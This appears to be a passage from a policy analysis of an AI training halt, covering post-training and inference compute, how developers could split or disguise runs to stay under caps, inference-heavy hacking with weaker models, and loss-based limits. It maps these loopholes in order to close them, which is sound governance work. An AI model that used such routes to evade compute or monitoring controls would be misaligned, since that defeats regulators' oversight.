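Raising the floor should still be harder than lowering it. If a cut turns out to be unnecessary, developers can start their runs later. If the regulator raises the floor too far and someone trains another model like T, the mistake may be irreversible, because Barnett regards verifying that a developer has deleted every copy of a model as an unsolved problem. A technical body could reasonably be allowed to lower the floor by itself but need the main governments' agreement to raise it.

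Finke warns that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little control, and a floor that in practice can only fall would give them little reason to stay. Regular reviews that could actually raise the floor would make the halt easier to accept.

Research restrictions could also make it easier to decide how far to raise the floor. MIRI suggests that scaling laws might give solid predictions once a halt had largely stopped algorithms and data from improving. Regulators could then raise the floor in small steps, checking the predictions against the models developers had trained before they allowed each further increase.

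## Compute spent after pretraining

A falling floor restricts new models but not those trained before the halt. Developers can keep improving these older models through post-training, and a run far below the floor may be enough to make one as capable as T.

### What a little post-training can do

Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge but almost no training in solving problems. Reinforcement learning provides that training by having the model attempt each problem many times while a grader scores the attempts. This stage produces reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

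The best-known early comparison is in an article Epoch AI wrote with policy staff from Google DeepMind. It compares two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-high, which is the reasoning model o1 set to high reasoning effort.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1-high |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 48% | 77% |
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) | 50% | 95% |

Epoch AI thinks o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and that the scores would barely have changed if OpenAI had spent that compute on more pretraining. Both the compute figure and the assumption that o1 started from GPT-4o are guesses. Part of the gain came from running o1 for longer on each question.

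More pretraining would have helped so little because the scaling curve is shallow at that point. With an exponent of 0.15, as in the earlier example, 10% more compute lowers the removable part of the loss by only 1.4%. Reinforcement learning starts on a much steeper part of its own curve.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from 2025, is a clearer case because its base model is public. It scored 10% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, when reinforcement learning began, and 71% after 8,000 training steps. Estimates of the compute this took differ about fivefold. Epoch AI puts it at 20% of the compute used to pretrain the base model, while *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts it at 3.75%, based on 100,000 H800 GPU-hours.

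If the chip-hours are right, a fifth is too high. Even at their full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed only 3.6×10^23 operations in that time, about 12% of the 3×10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues give for the base model, DeepSeek-V3. Chips also run well below full speed in reinforcement learning. At the 5–20% utilisation that Epoch AI assumed in a study of research spending, the total would be between 1.8×10^22 and 7×10^22 FLOP, or roughly 1–2% of pretraining.

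### How large reinforcement learning has become

Developers responded to these returns by putting much more compute into reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to its successor o3, and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Epoch AI estimated growth of about 10× every three to five months, compared with 4–5× a year for pretraining. At that pace, reinforcement learning that began at 1% of pretraining compute would catch up in less than a year. Its growth would then have to slow, because developers could no longer sustain it just by shifting more of their compute budget to reinforcement learning.

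At least one company has gone well past that point. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the compute behind this coding model went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. That is nearly six times as much as the base model took. The previous version, Composer 2, started from the same weights and scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Composer 2.5, trained with 25 times as many synthetic tasks and other changes, scored 69.3%, compared with 69.4% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 82.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI also reused a base model, building o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone.

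The gains have been uneven. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures showed a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Post-training is a particular worry for a danger trigger that concerns breaking into networks, because a program can check whether an attack worked. Checking whether advice would help an amateur in a laboratory is harder to automate.

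### How the returns scale

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest public study of this question, using more than 400,000 chip-hours. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R0 is the share of problems the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling it approaches, C is the reinforcement-learning compute, and B sets the curve's steepness. C_mid is the compute that delivers half the total gain. If B is 1, three times C_mid delivers three quarters of the gain and nine times C_mid delivers 90%, so most of the improvement comes early. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of training on a model with 8 billion parameters closely predicted the model's results at 100,000 chip-hours.

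The ceiling, A, depends on the method as well as the model. Using more precise arithmetic in one layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. A limit on compute would not stop a developer from making improvements like that.

Other results suggest that returns can last for a long time. In Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a 2026 report on a reasoning model, scores kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of compute over thousands of steps. This is compatible with an S-shaped curve, whose middle looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But it also means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying compute by the same factor, which takes a great deal of compute once reinforcement learning is as large as pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord emphasises this inefficiency in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Epoch AI replied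 that the data on scaling is thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

Both sides could be right, because their dispute is mostly about the next tenfold increase at the frontier, while a regulator has to worry about the first small run on a model that has had little reinforcement learning. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, made a similar distinction in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, attributing the gains from small amounts of compute to easy improvements that would eventually run out.

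The gain from post-training also depends on the base model. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that, among models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger ones learned more mathematics from the same amount of compute. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports that lower pretraining loss led to better results after reinforcement learning. A small run would therefore probably improve the models closest to T in size the most.

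None of this lets a regulator calculate how much post-training would be dangerous. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning still lacks a general rule for predictable scaling. They trained agents to play two video games and could predict the results of runs up to 100 times larger, but only after replacing the usual average score with a ranking based on which agent did better in each game. In one game, the best model size at first shrank as compute grew. They doubt that every kind of task has a scaling law, so a dangerous skill might not have one.

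### A small run on an old model

Suppose a developer finished a model, M, before the halt, using 10^26 FLOP of pretraining and hardly any reinforcement learning. M used a fifth of T's compute, so if it was pretrained with the same methods as T, it would need a fivefold efficiency gain to match T. Ho's estimates of the gains from individual post-training techniques start at about fivefold. The developer now plans to use 5×10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning on M.

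That is 0.5% of M's pretraining compute and a hundredth of the example floor. It is smaller than run D, and smaller even than the from-scratch training runs MIRI would prohibit. At the 2024 prices used earlier, it would cost $350,000, or perhaps a few times more because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. If M's weights are public, thousands of organisations could afford to try it.

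Low utilisation makes the run harder to hide on a small cluster. Sixteen H100s could perform 5×10^23 operations in a year under MIRI's assumption of 50% utilisation, but would need two and a half years at 20% and ten years at 5%.

### Counting the attempts

During reinforcement learning, some chips generate attempts and others use them to update the weights. Generating a token takes a third as much compute as training on it, so if the developer trains on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. Its share rises when the developer discards attempts. Khatri and colleagues had a model try each problem 16 times and scored each attempt against the average for that problem. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, there is no difference to learn from, so their recipe leaves the problem out of the weight update.

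The table shows what M's developer would report for the same run if the rules counted only the updates.

| Attempts used for training | Share of FLOP spent on generation | Reported total if only updates count |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 3.75×10^23 |
| One in four | 57% | 2.1×10^23 |
| One in 20 | 87% | 6.5×10^22 |

A halt should count the compute used to generate every attempt, including discarded ones. The European Commission's rule on private synthetic data already does this for models that may pose systemic risk. For other models, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning, but do not specify whether compute spent on generation counts.

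A similar question arises for graders, some of which are simple programs and others large AI models called reward models. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train reward models. Epoch AI considers this a serious gap and notes that OpenAI researchers credited such models with helping them reach gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A halt could at least count the compute used to run a grader, since that compute clearly belongs to one training run. The compute used to train the grader is harder to assign, because a developer may use the same grader for many models.

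Chip records alone give only a rough total, because the total also depends on utilisation. M's run would take 1,000 H100s about one month at 20% utilisation and four months at 5%. An inspector who assumed 50%, as the Commission did in one of its examples, would overestimate the total by a factor of 2.5 to 10. Logs of how many tokens the developer generated and trained on would give a better estimate. For a model with 400 billion active parameters that trains on every attempt, 5×10^23 FLOP corresponds to about 160 billion tokens, or 10 million attempts of 16,000 tokens.

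Inspectors would also struggle to recognise the run from outside, because the chips that generate attempts are running inference, just like chips that answer customers' questions. The clearest difference is that the weights keep changing. In the set-up Khatri and colleagues recommend, the training chips send new weights to the generating chips after every update. A regulator could therefore require developers to log each weight change on their inference machines, and could check that models the developers have declared finished stay the same.

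### Three ways to limit post-training

A regulator could add post-training compute to the model's original total, cap it separately, or limit it to a share of the base model's compute. The table applies each rule to M.

| Rule | Further training allowed for M | Run of 5×10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Add to the original total, floor of 5×10^25 | none | stops |
| Add to the original total, floor of 2×10^26 | just under 10^26 | continues |
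| MIRI's separate cap | 10^23 | stops |
| EU one-third test, used as a limit | 3.3×10^25 | continues |

The Commission adds the compute together when a model's original developer trains it further. Any later training by that developer, or on its behalf, counts towards the same model's total, even after release. M's total would rise only from 10^26 to 1.005×10^26 FLOP, so the outcome depends on the size of the base model. M is already above the example floor, so its developer could not train it any further. The developer of a model the size of run C, at 4×10^25 FLOP, could add almost 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, 20 times as much as M's developer wants to use.

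MIRI's draft agreement prohibits post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for other training, and treats any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Scher and colleagues explain that developers have openly released the weights of many models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Governments cannot stop people from using these models but can stop people from making large changes to them. M's run would be five times over the cap.

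A fixed cap also allows less training data for larger models, because each token takes more compute. This is useful in a halt, since larger models seem to learn more from the same compute and are more likely to be close to T already. The cap is hard to choose, and MIRI acknowledges that the effect of post-training compute on performance is very uncertain. Based on the chip-hour figures, the run that took R1-Zero from 10% to 71% would have been under 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's agreement would still have required inspectors to approve the run, because it was above 10^22.

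The EU uses its one-third test for a different purpose, to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's legal duties. It does so if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For M, that limit is 3.3×10^25 FLOP, 67 times the planned run. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP, still well above the planned run. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning falls below the limit, as the Commission intended. Composer 2.5 would exceed it about 17 times over, but neither o1 nor R1-Zero would have reached it.

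The Commission chose a share because training a larger model on the same data takes proportionally more compute, and it wanted to treat models of every size equally. A much smaller share would catch M's run. At 0.1%, the limit for M would equal MIRI's cap. But MIRI's fixed cap is the better starting point for a halt, because a share allows the most further training for the models that are probably nearest to the trigger. A 0.1% share would allow 5×10^23 FLOP for a model as large as T and only 5×10^21 for one trained with 5×10^24 FLOP.

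### Updates without a clear end

MIRI's cap applies to each run, so M's developer could divide the work into five runs of 10^23 FLOP. Some developers no longer have separate runs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its model on customers' use of it. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into scores, updates the weights, tests the result and releases it. It repeats this cycle about every five hours. The measured gains were modest. For example, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the customer's code.

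But small updates add up quickly. Suppose M has 400 billion active parameters and its developer trains it on 2 billion tokens of customer use every five hours. Including the compute for generation, each update takes 6.4×10^21 FLOP, which is below even MIRI's monitoring limit. Together, the updates would pass 10^23 FLOP in a little over three days, 5×10^23 in just over two weeks, and 10^25 within a year.

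The cap therefore has to cover all the training a model receives over some period. With a cap of 10^23 FLOP a year, M would need updates in five different years to reach 5×10^23. If the count restarted every three months, the developer could reach that total in just over 12 months. If the count restarted each calendar year, a developer could use one year's allowance in the last week of December and the next year's in the first week of January. A rolling limit on the previous 12 months would prevent this.

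A lifetime total would never reset. Once M had been trained with 10^23 FLOP after the halt began, its weights could not be changed again. A lifetime total gives the strongest protection, but the regulator would have to track every descendant of M. Each copy should inherit the compute already used on its parent, and a model assembled from several copies should carry the sum of their compute. Microsoft AI, for instance, trained three specialist versions of MAI-Thinking-1 and then consolidated their abilities in one model. Without the summing rule, five teams could each train a copy of M with 10^23 FLOP and combine the results. Inspectors could track declared models under these rules, but not anonymous copies of public weights.

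Neither kind of total accounts for training before the halt. A model that has already had a lot of reinforcement learning may have little left to gain, while a model like M could improve much more with the same allowance. Post-training methods will also improve, so the cap would have to fall over time, as the floor does.

### The cost to safety training and narrow uses

Developers use post-training to make models safer as well as more capable. During a halt, they might need it to teach a model to refuse a newly discovered kind of dangerous request. Counting all later compute toward a model's original total would be the most harmful of these rules, because it would bar further training of every model above the floor. Even a hospital could not adapt M to its own records. With 400 billion active parameters and a billion tokens of text, that job would take 2.4×10^21 FLOP. It would need no approval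 under MIRI's cap, and the one-third test would not affect it either.

A separate cap on post-training compute would mainly affect large safety projects and specialist models that need a lot of reinforcement learning. A yearly allowance would delay some of this work, while a lifetime total could leave a developer unable to fix a fault found after the allowance had run out. Developers might save some of their allowance for emergencies, but a company that trained continuously on customer use would have to stop that training almost at once.

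The exemptions in MIRI's agreement mention safety evaluations but not safety training, which should have an explicit exemption with its own compute allowance. Safety training is hard to separate from other training. Microsoft AI, for example, trained one of its specialist models for helpfulness and safety together, because a model that learns only to refuse becomes less useful. Inspectors could approve the tasks and graders in advance, then test the model before and after safety training for the ability that prompted the halt. If that ability had improved, the developer would have to return to the earlier weights.

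## Compute spent when a model is used

Limits on training, including post-training, do not affect a finished model. Its users can still get better results from it by using more compute on each task, without changing its weights.

### Longer reasoning, more attempts and more agents

The simplest way to use more compute when running a model is to let it work for longer. It can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. When its record of the work grows too long, software can replace the older parts with a summary.

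A user can also run many separate attempts and keep the best one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 45 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons. The user also needs a way to recognise the successful attempt, which is easier for a break-in than for a medical diagnosis.

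Teams of agents combine both approaches. One copy of a model might divide up a job while others work on the parts and check each other's results.

Toby Ord found that using 100 times as much inference often raises a benchmark score from about 20% to about 80%, or roughly nine percentage points per doubling. Some scores rise more slowly or level off below 80%. Ord estimated that the same improvement would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI, which doubts that figure.

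Measurements from 2026 are more mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models much larger token budgets than published tests usually allow. A budget covers all the tokens a model reads and writes during one attempt at a task, including any answers it revises.

| Test | Increase in budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
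|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The medical scores barely changed with 625 times as many tokens. Scores on the two software tests rose little because the usual token budgets were already large. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and gains varied widely between models.

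Performance on hacking tasks improves more consistently with extra compute. McFadyen and several of her co-authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested ten models on 71 short hacking exercises. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of a skilled person's work to about 14. The 14-hour figure is rough because AISI has also found that, without the 2.5-million-token cap, models succeed too often on its tasks for it to calculate how long a task they can complete.

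Extra compute may help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised success on a set of hacking challenges but did not meaningfully improve results on a test of defensive security work.

### Matching a larger model with run D

Since training and inference both improve results, a developer can save on one by spending more on the other. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord suggests a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

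effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 6×10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds up to 10^27.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026), then a fellow at MIRI, found a similar rate in public test results. Models trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 25 times as much inference to match the same performance. This estimate is very approximate. On the science test behind it, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with 10^25 FLOP reached with 111,300, only 14 times as many. The estimate also measures inference in tokens, and smaller models use less compute per token.

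This example assumes that each tenfold cut in training compute requires 25 times as much inference compute, and that run D uses the same methods as T. D needs only 5×10^24 FLOP of training, a tenth of the example floor, so its developer can finish it during the halt. The table shows how much it would cost for D's model to match larger models on a task that costs them $10. Ten dollars is about the average cost of a hacking attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

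| Model to match | Training compute relative to D | Extra inference D needs | D's cost for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 8 times | 18 times | $180 |
| B | 40 times | 170 times | $1,700 |
| T | 100 times | 625 times | $6,250 |

The last figure depends heavily on how much extra inference compute is needed to make up for less training compute. If cutting training compute tenfold required only 10 times as much inference compute, D could match T for $1,000. If it required 100 times as much, matching T would cost $100,000.

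A company with millions of customers could not afford to run D this way, but a criminal group that wanted to break into one network might. At the prices used earlier, training costs $3.5 million for D and $350 million for T, so D would be cheaper overall for anyone with fewer than about 55,000 such tasks.

### Where the trade stops working

No single exchange rate between training and inference compute applies to every task. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that small models have beaten larger ones in some experiments by using more inference, but those results depend on the tasks, the scoring and how the experimenters counted compute. Epoch AI thinks the trade works only over a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude, and D would need nearly three orders of magnitude to match T.

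The smaller model also has to be able to do the task at least occasionally, because no number of attempts will help if its chance of success is zero. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period studied, and that models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens.

Larger models tend to have the advantage on harder tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which took nine times as much compute to train. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens, while on an easier test the smaller one gained more. Each result rests on only two settings per model. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model, in which the advantage of extra inference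 over extra training shrinks as tasks get harder.

Agents that are stuck often waste extra tokens. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), the most expensive runs of coding agents involved much more repeated viewing and editing, and accuracy stopped rising. The agents in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) had to improve other models. On harder tasks, more tokens helped them refine their first strategy but not find a better one.

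These limits are rising, however. On most of the benchmarks Ruiloba Portilla examined, newer models could benefit from more tokens before their scores levelled off. Ord points out that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. A cap on post-training would slow this trend, but developers could still improve the software that gives agents their tools and memory, which requires no training.

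### The inference budget in the trigger test

The same model can pass or fail a danger test depending on how many tokens it is allowed to use. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If a 20% success rate triggered the halt, the token limit chosen for the test would determine whether every large training run had to stop.

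Companies' own capability thresholds can leave open how much compute a model may use to meet them. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal. This definition sets no limit on tokens, time or money.

The legal definition of the trigger should therefore state the budget for each attempt, the number of attempts, the tools available and the feedback the model gets. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models revise their answers on Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points if the models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 if they did not. An attacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked, so a hacking test should tell the model whether each attempt succeeded.

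Testers could choose the budget by raising it until the score stops improving. McFadyen and colleagues treat the score as nearly flat when, at the current rate of improvement, a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. Testers might also stop once a run costs more than a plausible attacker would pay. A larger budget does not always help a model that runs out of tokens. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report on a joint testing exercise, one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed, but doubling its limit to 5 million barely helped.

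The inference budget also affects the compute band. A larger budget lets smaller models trigger the halt, which lowers any floor set as a share of the trigger model's compute. Testers should use the same budget for new and old models when they measure how fast training methods are improving. Otherwise they could mistake the effect of extra inference for better training.

A budget in dollars buys more inference each year, so a model could cross the trigger long after its release without further training. The regulator would therefore have to retest older models regularly. A budget in tokens would make results easier to compare over time, but it would gradually fall behind what attackers could afford.

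### Ways to govern inference

Even with a well-defined trigger, people could still use a model like D with far more inference than its developer intended. The regulator could accept this risk and leave inference unrestricted. MIRI's draft agreement does so for existing models because, as *The Closing Window* explains, its drafters do not consider those models catastrophically dangerous. Barnett adds that if a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor inference as well. After a trigger, T might be such a model, so unrestricted inference would be defensible only for much weaker models.

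A second option is to lower the training floor by a margin. If the regulator thinks users could benefit from using 100 times the compute budget of the trigger test, that is equivalent to 27 times as much training compute at the exchange rate assumed for D. The floor would then fall from 5×10^25 to about 1.9×10^24 FLOP, and D would have to stop. If users could benefit from only 10 times the test budget, the floor would fall to 9.6×10^24 FLOP and D could continue. A larger test budget reduces the margin needed, because users would then gain less by exceeding it.

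This approach does not require monitoring users, but it stops many runs whose models nobody would use with that much compute. Ord suggests applying a lower threshold only to models with post-training that helps them benefit from large amounts of inference. Since reasoning training has become routine, that would probably cover most new models. He sees a more serious problem with adding inference compute to a model's training total. Current thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, whereas the new total would depend on what each user did with a model.

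Monitoring or capping inference would target use directly. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act, President Biden's former executive order and the UK's voluntary code all ignore inference. Ansari rated 20 possible ways to govern inference and judged that the technology needed for 15 of them was already in commercial use. For example, providers count the tokens in each request, identify account holders and limit how fast each customer can use a model. A second reviewer checked seven of the 20 ratings and agreed exactly with five.

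None of the 20 would be adequate against a technically capable government that ran the model itself. The ratings assume a commercial provider, so they are of little use for assessing people who run open models on their own chips. Even on a commercial service, a customer could spread one large job over many accounts.

A spending cap would do little to contain a model as strong as T. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs. The quickest run used an estimated $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test had no active defenders, AISI had switched off the model's safeguards,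 and a setup error gave it a head start, so a real attack would probably cost more.

A cap low enough to prevent a $50 run would also block much ordinary work. A cap of $1,000 per task could keep D from matching T in the example, if the company running D could tell which requests belonged to the same task. Governments would need to control who could use T and for what. Barnett describes two approaches: detecting prohibited work and verifying that chips run only approved models.

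The remaining option is to count inference when a developer trains on its output. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, separates this from inference for customers because it has different consequences. A developer could run D with a large amount of inference compute on a set of problems, train it on the best answers, and repeat the process with the improved model. The improved model could then do, with the usual amount of compute, some of what D could do only with a large amount. AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence that companies run such a loop with language models, but argues that falling inference costs make it practical.

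Suppose D has 83 billion active parameters and spends 100 million tokens on each of a million problems. Generating those tokens takes about 1.7×10^25 FLOP, more than three times D's original training. If the developer then trains D on a 10,000-token solution to each problem, that training takes only 5×10^21 FLOP, half the amount at which MIRI would begin monitoring. A halt should count both amounts, as with other synthetic data. Developers would have to log inference as they ran it, since they might decide to train on the solutions months later.

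### Whether dangerous inference needs a large cluster

Barnett suggests that inference scaling may be less of a threat than it seems. If dangerous capabilities require a lot of inference, they may be reachable only on large clusters that governments already monitor.

The example of D partly supports this argument. If T has a trillion active parameters, processing 50 million tokens takes about 10^20 FLOP. D would need 625 times as much compute to match T, or about 6×10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster MIRI would leave unmonitored, could do this in 46 days at 50% utilisation, or in seven and a half months at 10%. At 50% utilisation, 1,000 chips could do it in less than a day if D could divide the work into parallel attempts. Attacking hundreds of targets quickly would therefore require a large cluster, but attacking one target over weeks or months would not.

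The argument does not apply to T itself. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few. If T's weights leaked, small clusters could run it without any of D's extra compute.

Large clusters would not necessarily be safe either. After a sudden halt, inspectors might be watching only for training, and D's work would look like ordinary customer service. The amount of legitimate work that could hide it is also growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

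Falling costs weaken Barnett's argument further. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability through inference falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 but only 5 million that December. Each token from the later model cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate for running a broad set of benchmarks is a 73-fold fall a year, but it varies greatly with the capability level.

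At Epoch AI's rate of price decline, a task that costs D's user $6,250 would cost between $625 and $1,250 a year later. A halt would slow part of this decline, because much of it comes from distilling large models into small ones. Cheaper chips and more efficient software would still reduce the price of running D. If improvements also reduced the compute needed tenfold, the 16-chip cluster could finish the task in under five days.

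A regulator could leave inference on weaker models unrestricted at first and rely on monitoring large clusters, as long as testers regularly ran the strongest permitted models on the trigger tasks with very large compute budgets. If one of those models matched T, the regulator would have to restrict that model's use and lower the floor for new training runs.

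## Limits on measured loss or capability instead of compute

A regulator that limited the results of training instead of the compute used would not have to estimate any developer's efficiency. The case for doing so has grown stronger as frontier runs have become smaller. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer may soon be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any run. A floor set in raw FLOP would have to keep falling to cover that developer, while a limit on pretraining loss could stay the same because better methods lower the loss a run reaches, however few FLOP it uses.

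### A halt rule based on loss

If the regulator measures efficiency by loss, two runs with the same effective compute finish with the same loss. A loss limit is therefore a limit on effective compute, but the regulator can apply it without working out an efficiency factor or seeing a rival's recipe. It would stop any run for which

loss on a shared test text ≤ T's loss + m

where m is a safety margin. Suppose T's loss on the text is 1.70, of which 1.50 would remain however much compute a developer added, and the scaling exponent is 0.15, as in the earlier examples. A run with half of T's effective compute would finish at about 1.722, so a margin of 0.022 does the same job as an effective-compute floor of one half. The table applies that limit to run C, which has 8% of T's raw compute.

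| Efficiency of C's methods relative to T's | C's final loss | When the limit stops C |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.792 | never |
| 4 times | 1.737 | never |
| 12.5 times | 1.700 | halfway through |
| 26 times | 1.679 | a quarter of the way through |

If methods became ten times as efficient during a year of the halt, the limit would still be 1.722, but developers would reach it with a tenth of the compute. The regulator would not need to know the catch-up rate for pretraining, which is the most uncertain number in any schedule for lowering a raw floor.

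The drawback is that a loss limit acts later than a compute floor. An inspector can refuse an oversized run before it starts, but can only measure loss once the model is partly trained. With a margin of 0.022, the developer of an efficient run would already have a model with half of T's effective compute when ordered to stop.

A regulator could decide whether to allow a training run before it starts by requiring the developer to forecast the final loss from smaller runs, and refusing the run if the forecast was below the limit. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model's development, say that test loss scales predictably, and Kaplan says that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Checks during the run would then catch forecasts that were wrong or dishonest.

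Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run, which noticeably lowers the loss. A checkpoint from the middle of a run therefore has a higher loss than a finished model trained with the same compute. Inspectors could correct for this by training a copy of the checkpoint through a short, standard version of that last phase and then measuring the copy's loss. In the example, an error of 0.01 in measured loss near the limit is equivalent to an error of about a third in effective compute.

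### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

The idea of pacing AI by loss comes from OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as building a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, of a very large body of data, and argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from pretraining. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, whose logarithm is the pretraining loss, and to stay within each shared limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

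Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, although he acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stands. The test data is OpenAI's internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The code is not public, so OpenAI can be fairly sure that its models have not trained on it. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November.

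Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, an assessment for the AI Futures Project, list four difficulties that Pachocki himself names:

- Losses are hard to compare between companies.
- A loss figure is detached from evaluations that anyone could act on.
- Loss leaves out progress made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that a model could reach.

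Loss is hard to compare across companies partly because they split text into tokens differently and train on different data. Larsen and his co-authors think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the frontier companies. For a halt, the regulator would have to keep the test set secret and measure loss per byte, as it would when testing efficiency.

The disconnect between loss and evaluation results is a serious problem for anyone who has to choose a loss limit in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A scale-wide halt partly avoids this problem because the regulator knows that a model with T's loss, after T's post-training, crossed the danger trigger.

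The unknown lowest loss also matters less, because the regulator measures from T and the unknown affects only the size of the margin. If the lowest loss were 1.40 instead of 1.50, a limit of 1.722 would correspond to about 62% of T's effective compute instead of half. The remaining problem is progress outside pretraining, which became the main subject of the replies to Pachocki.

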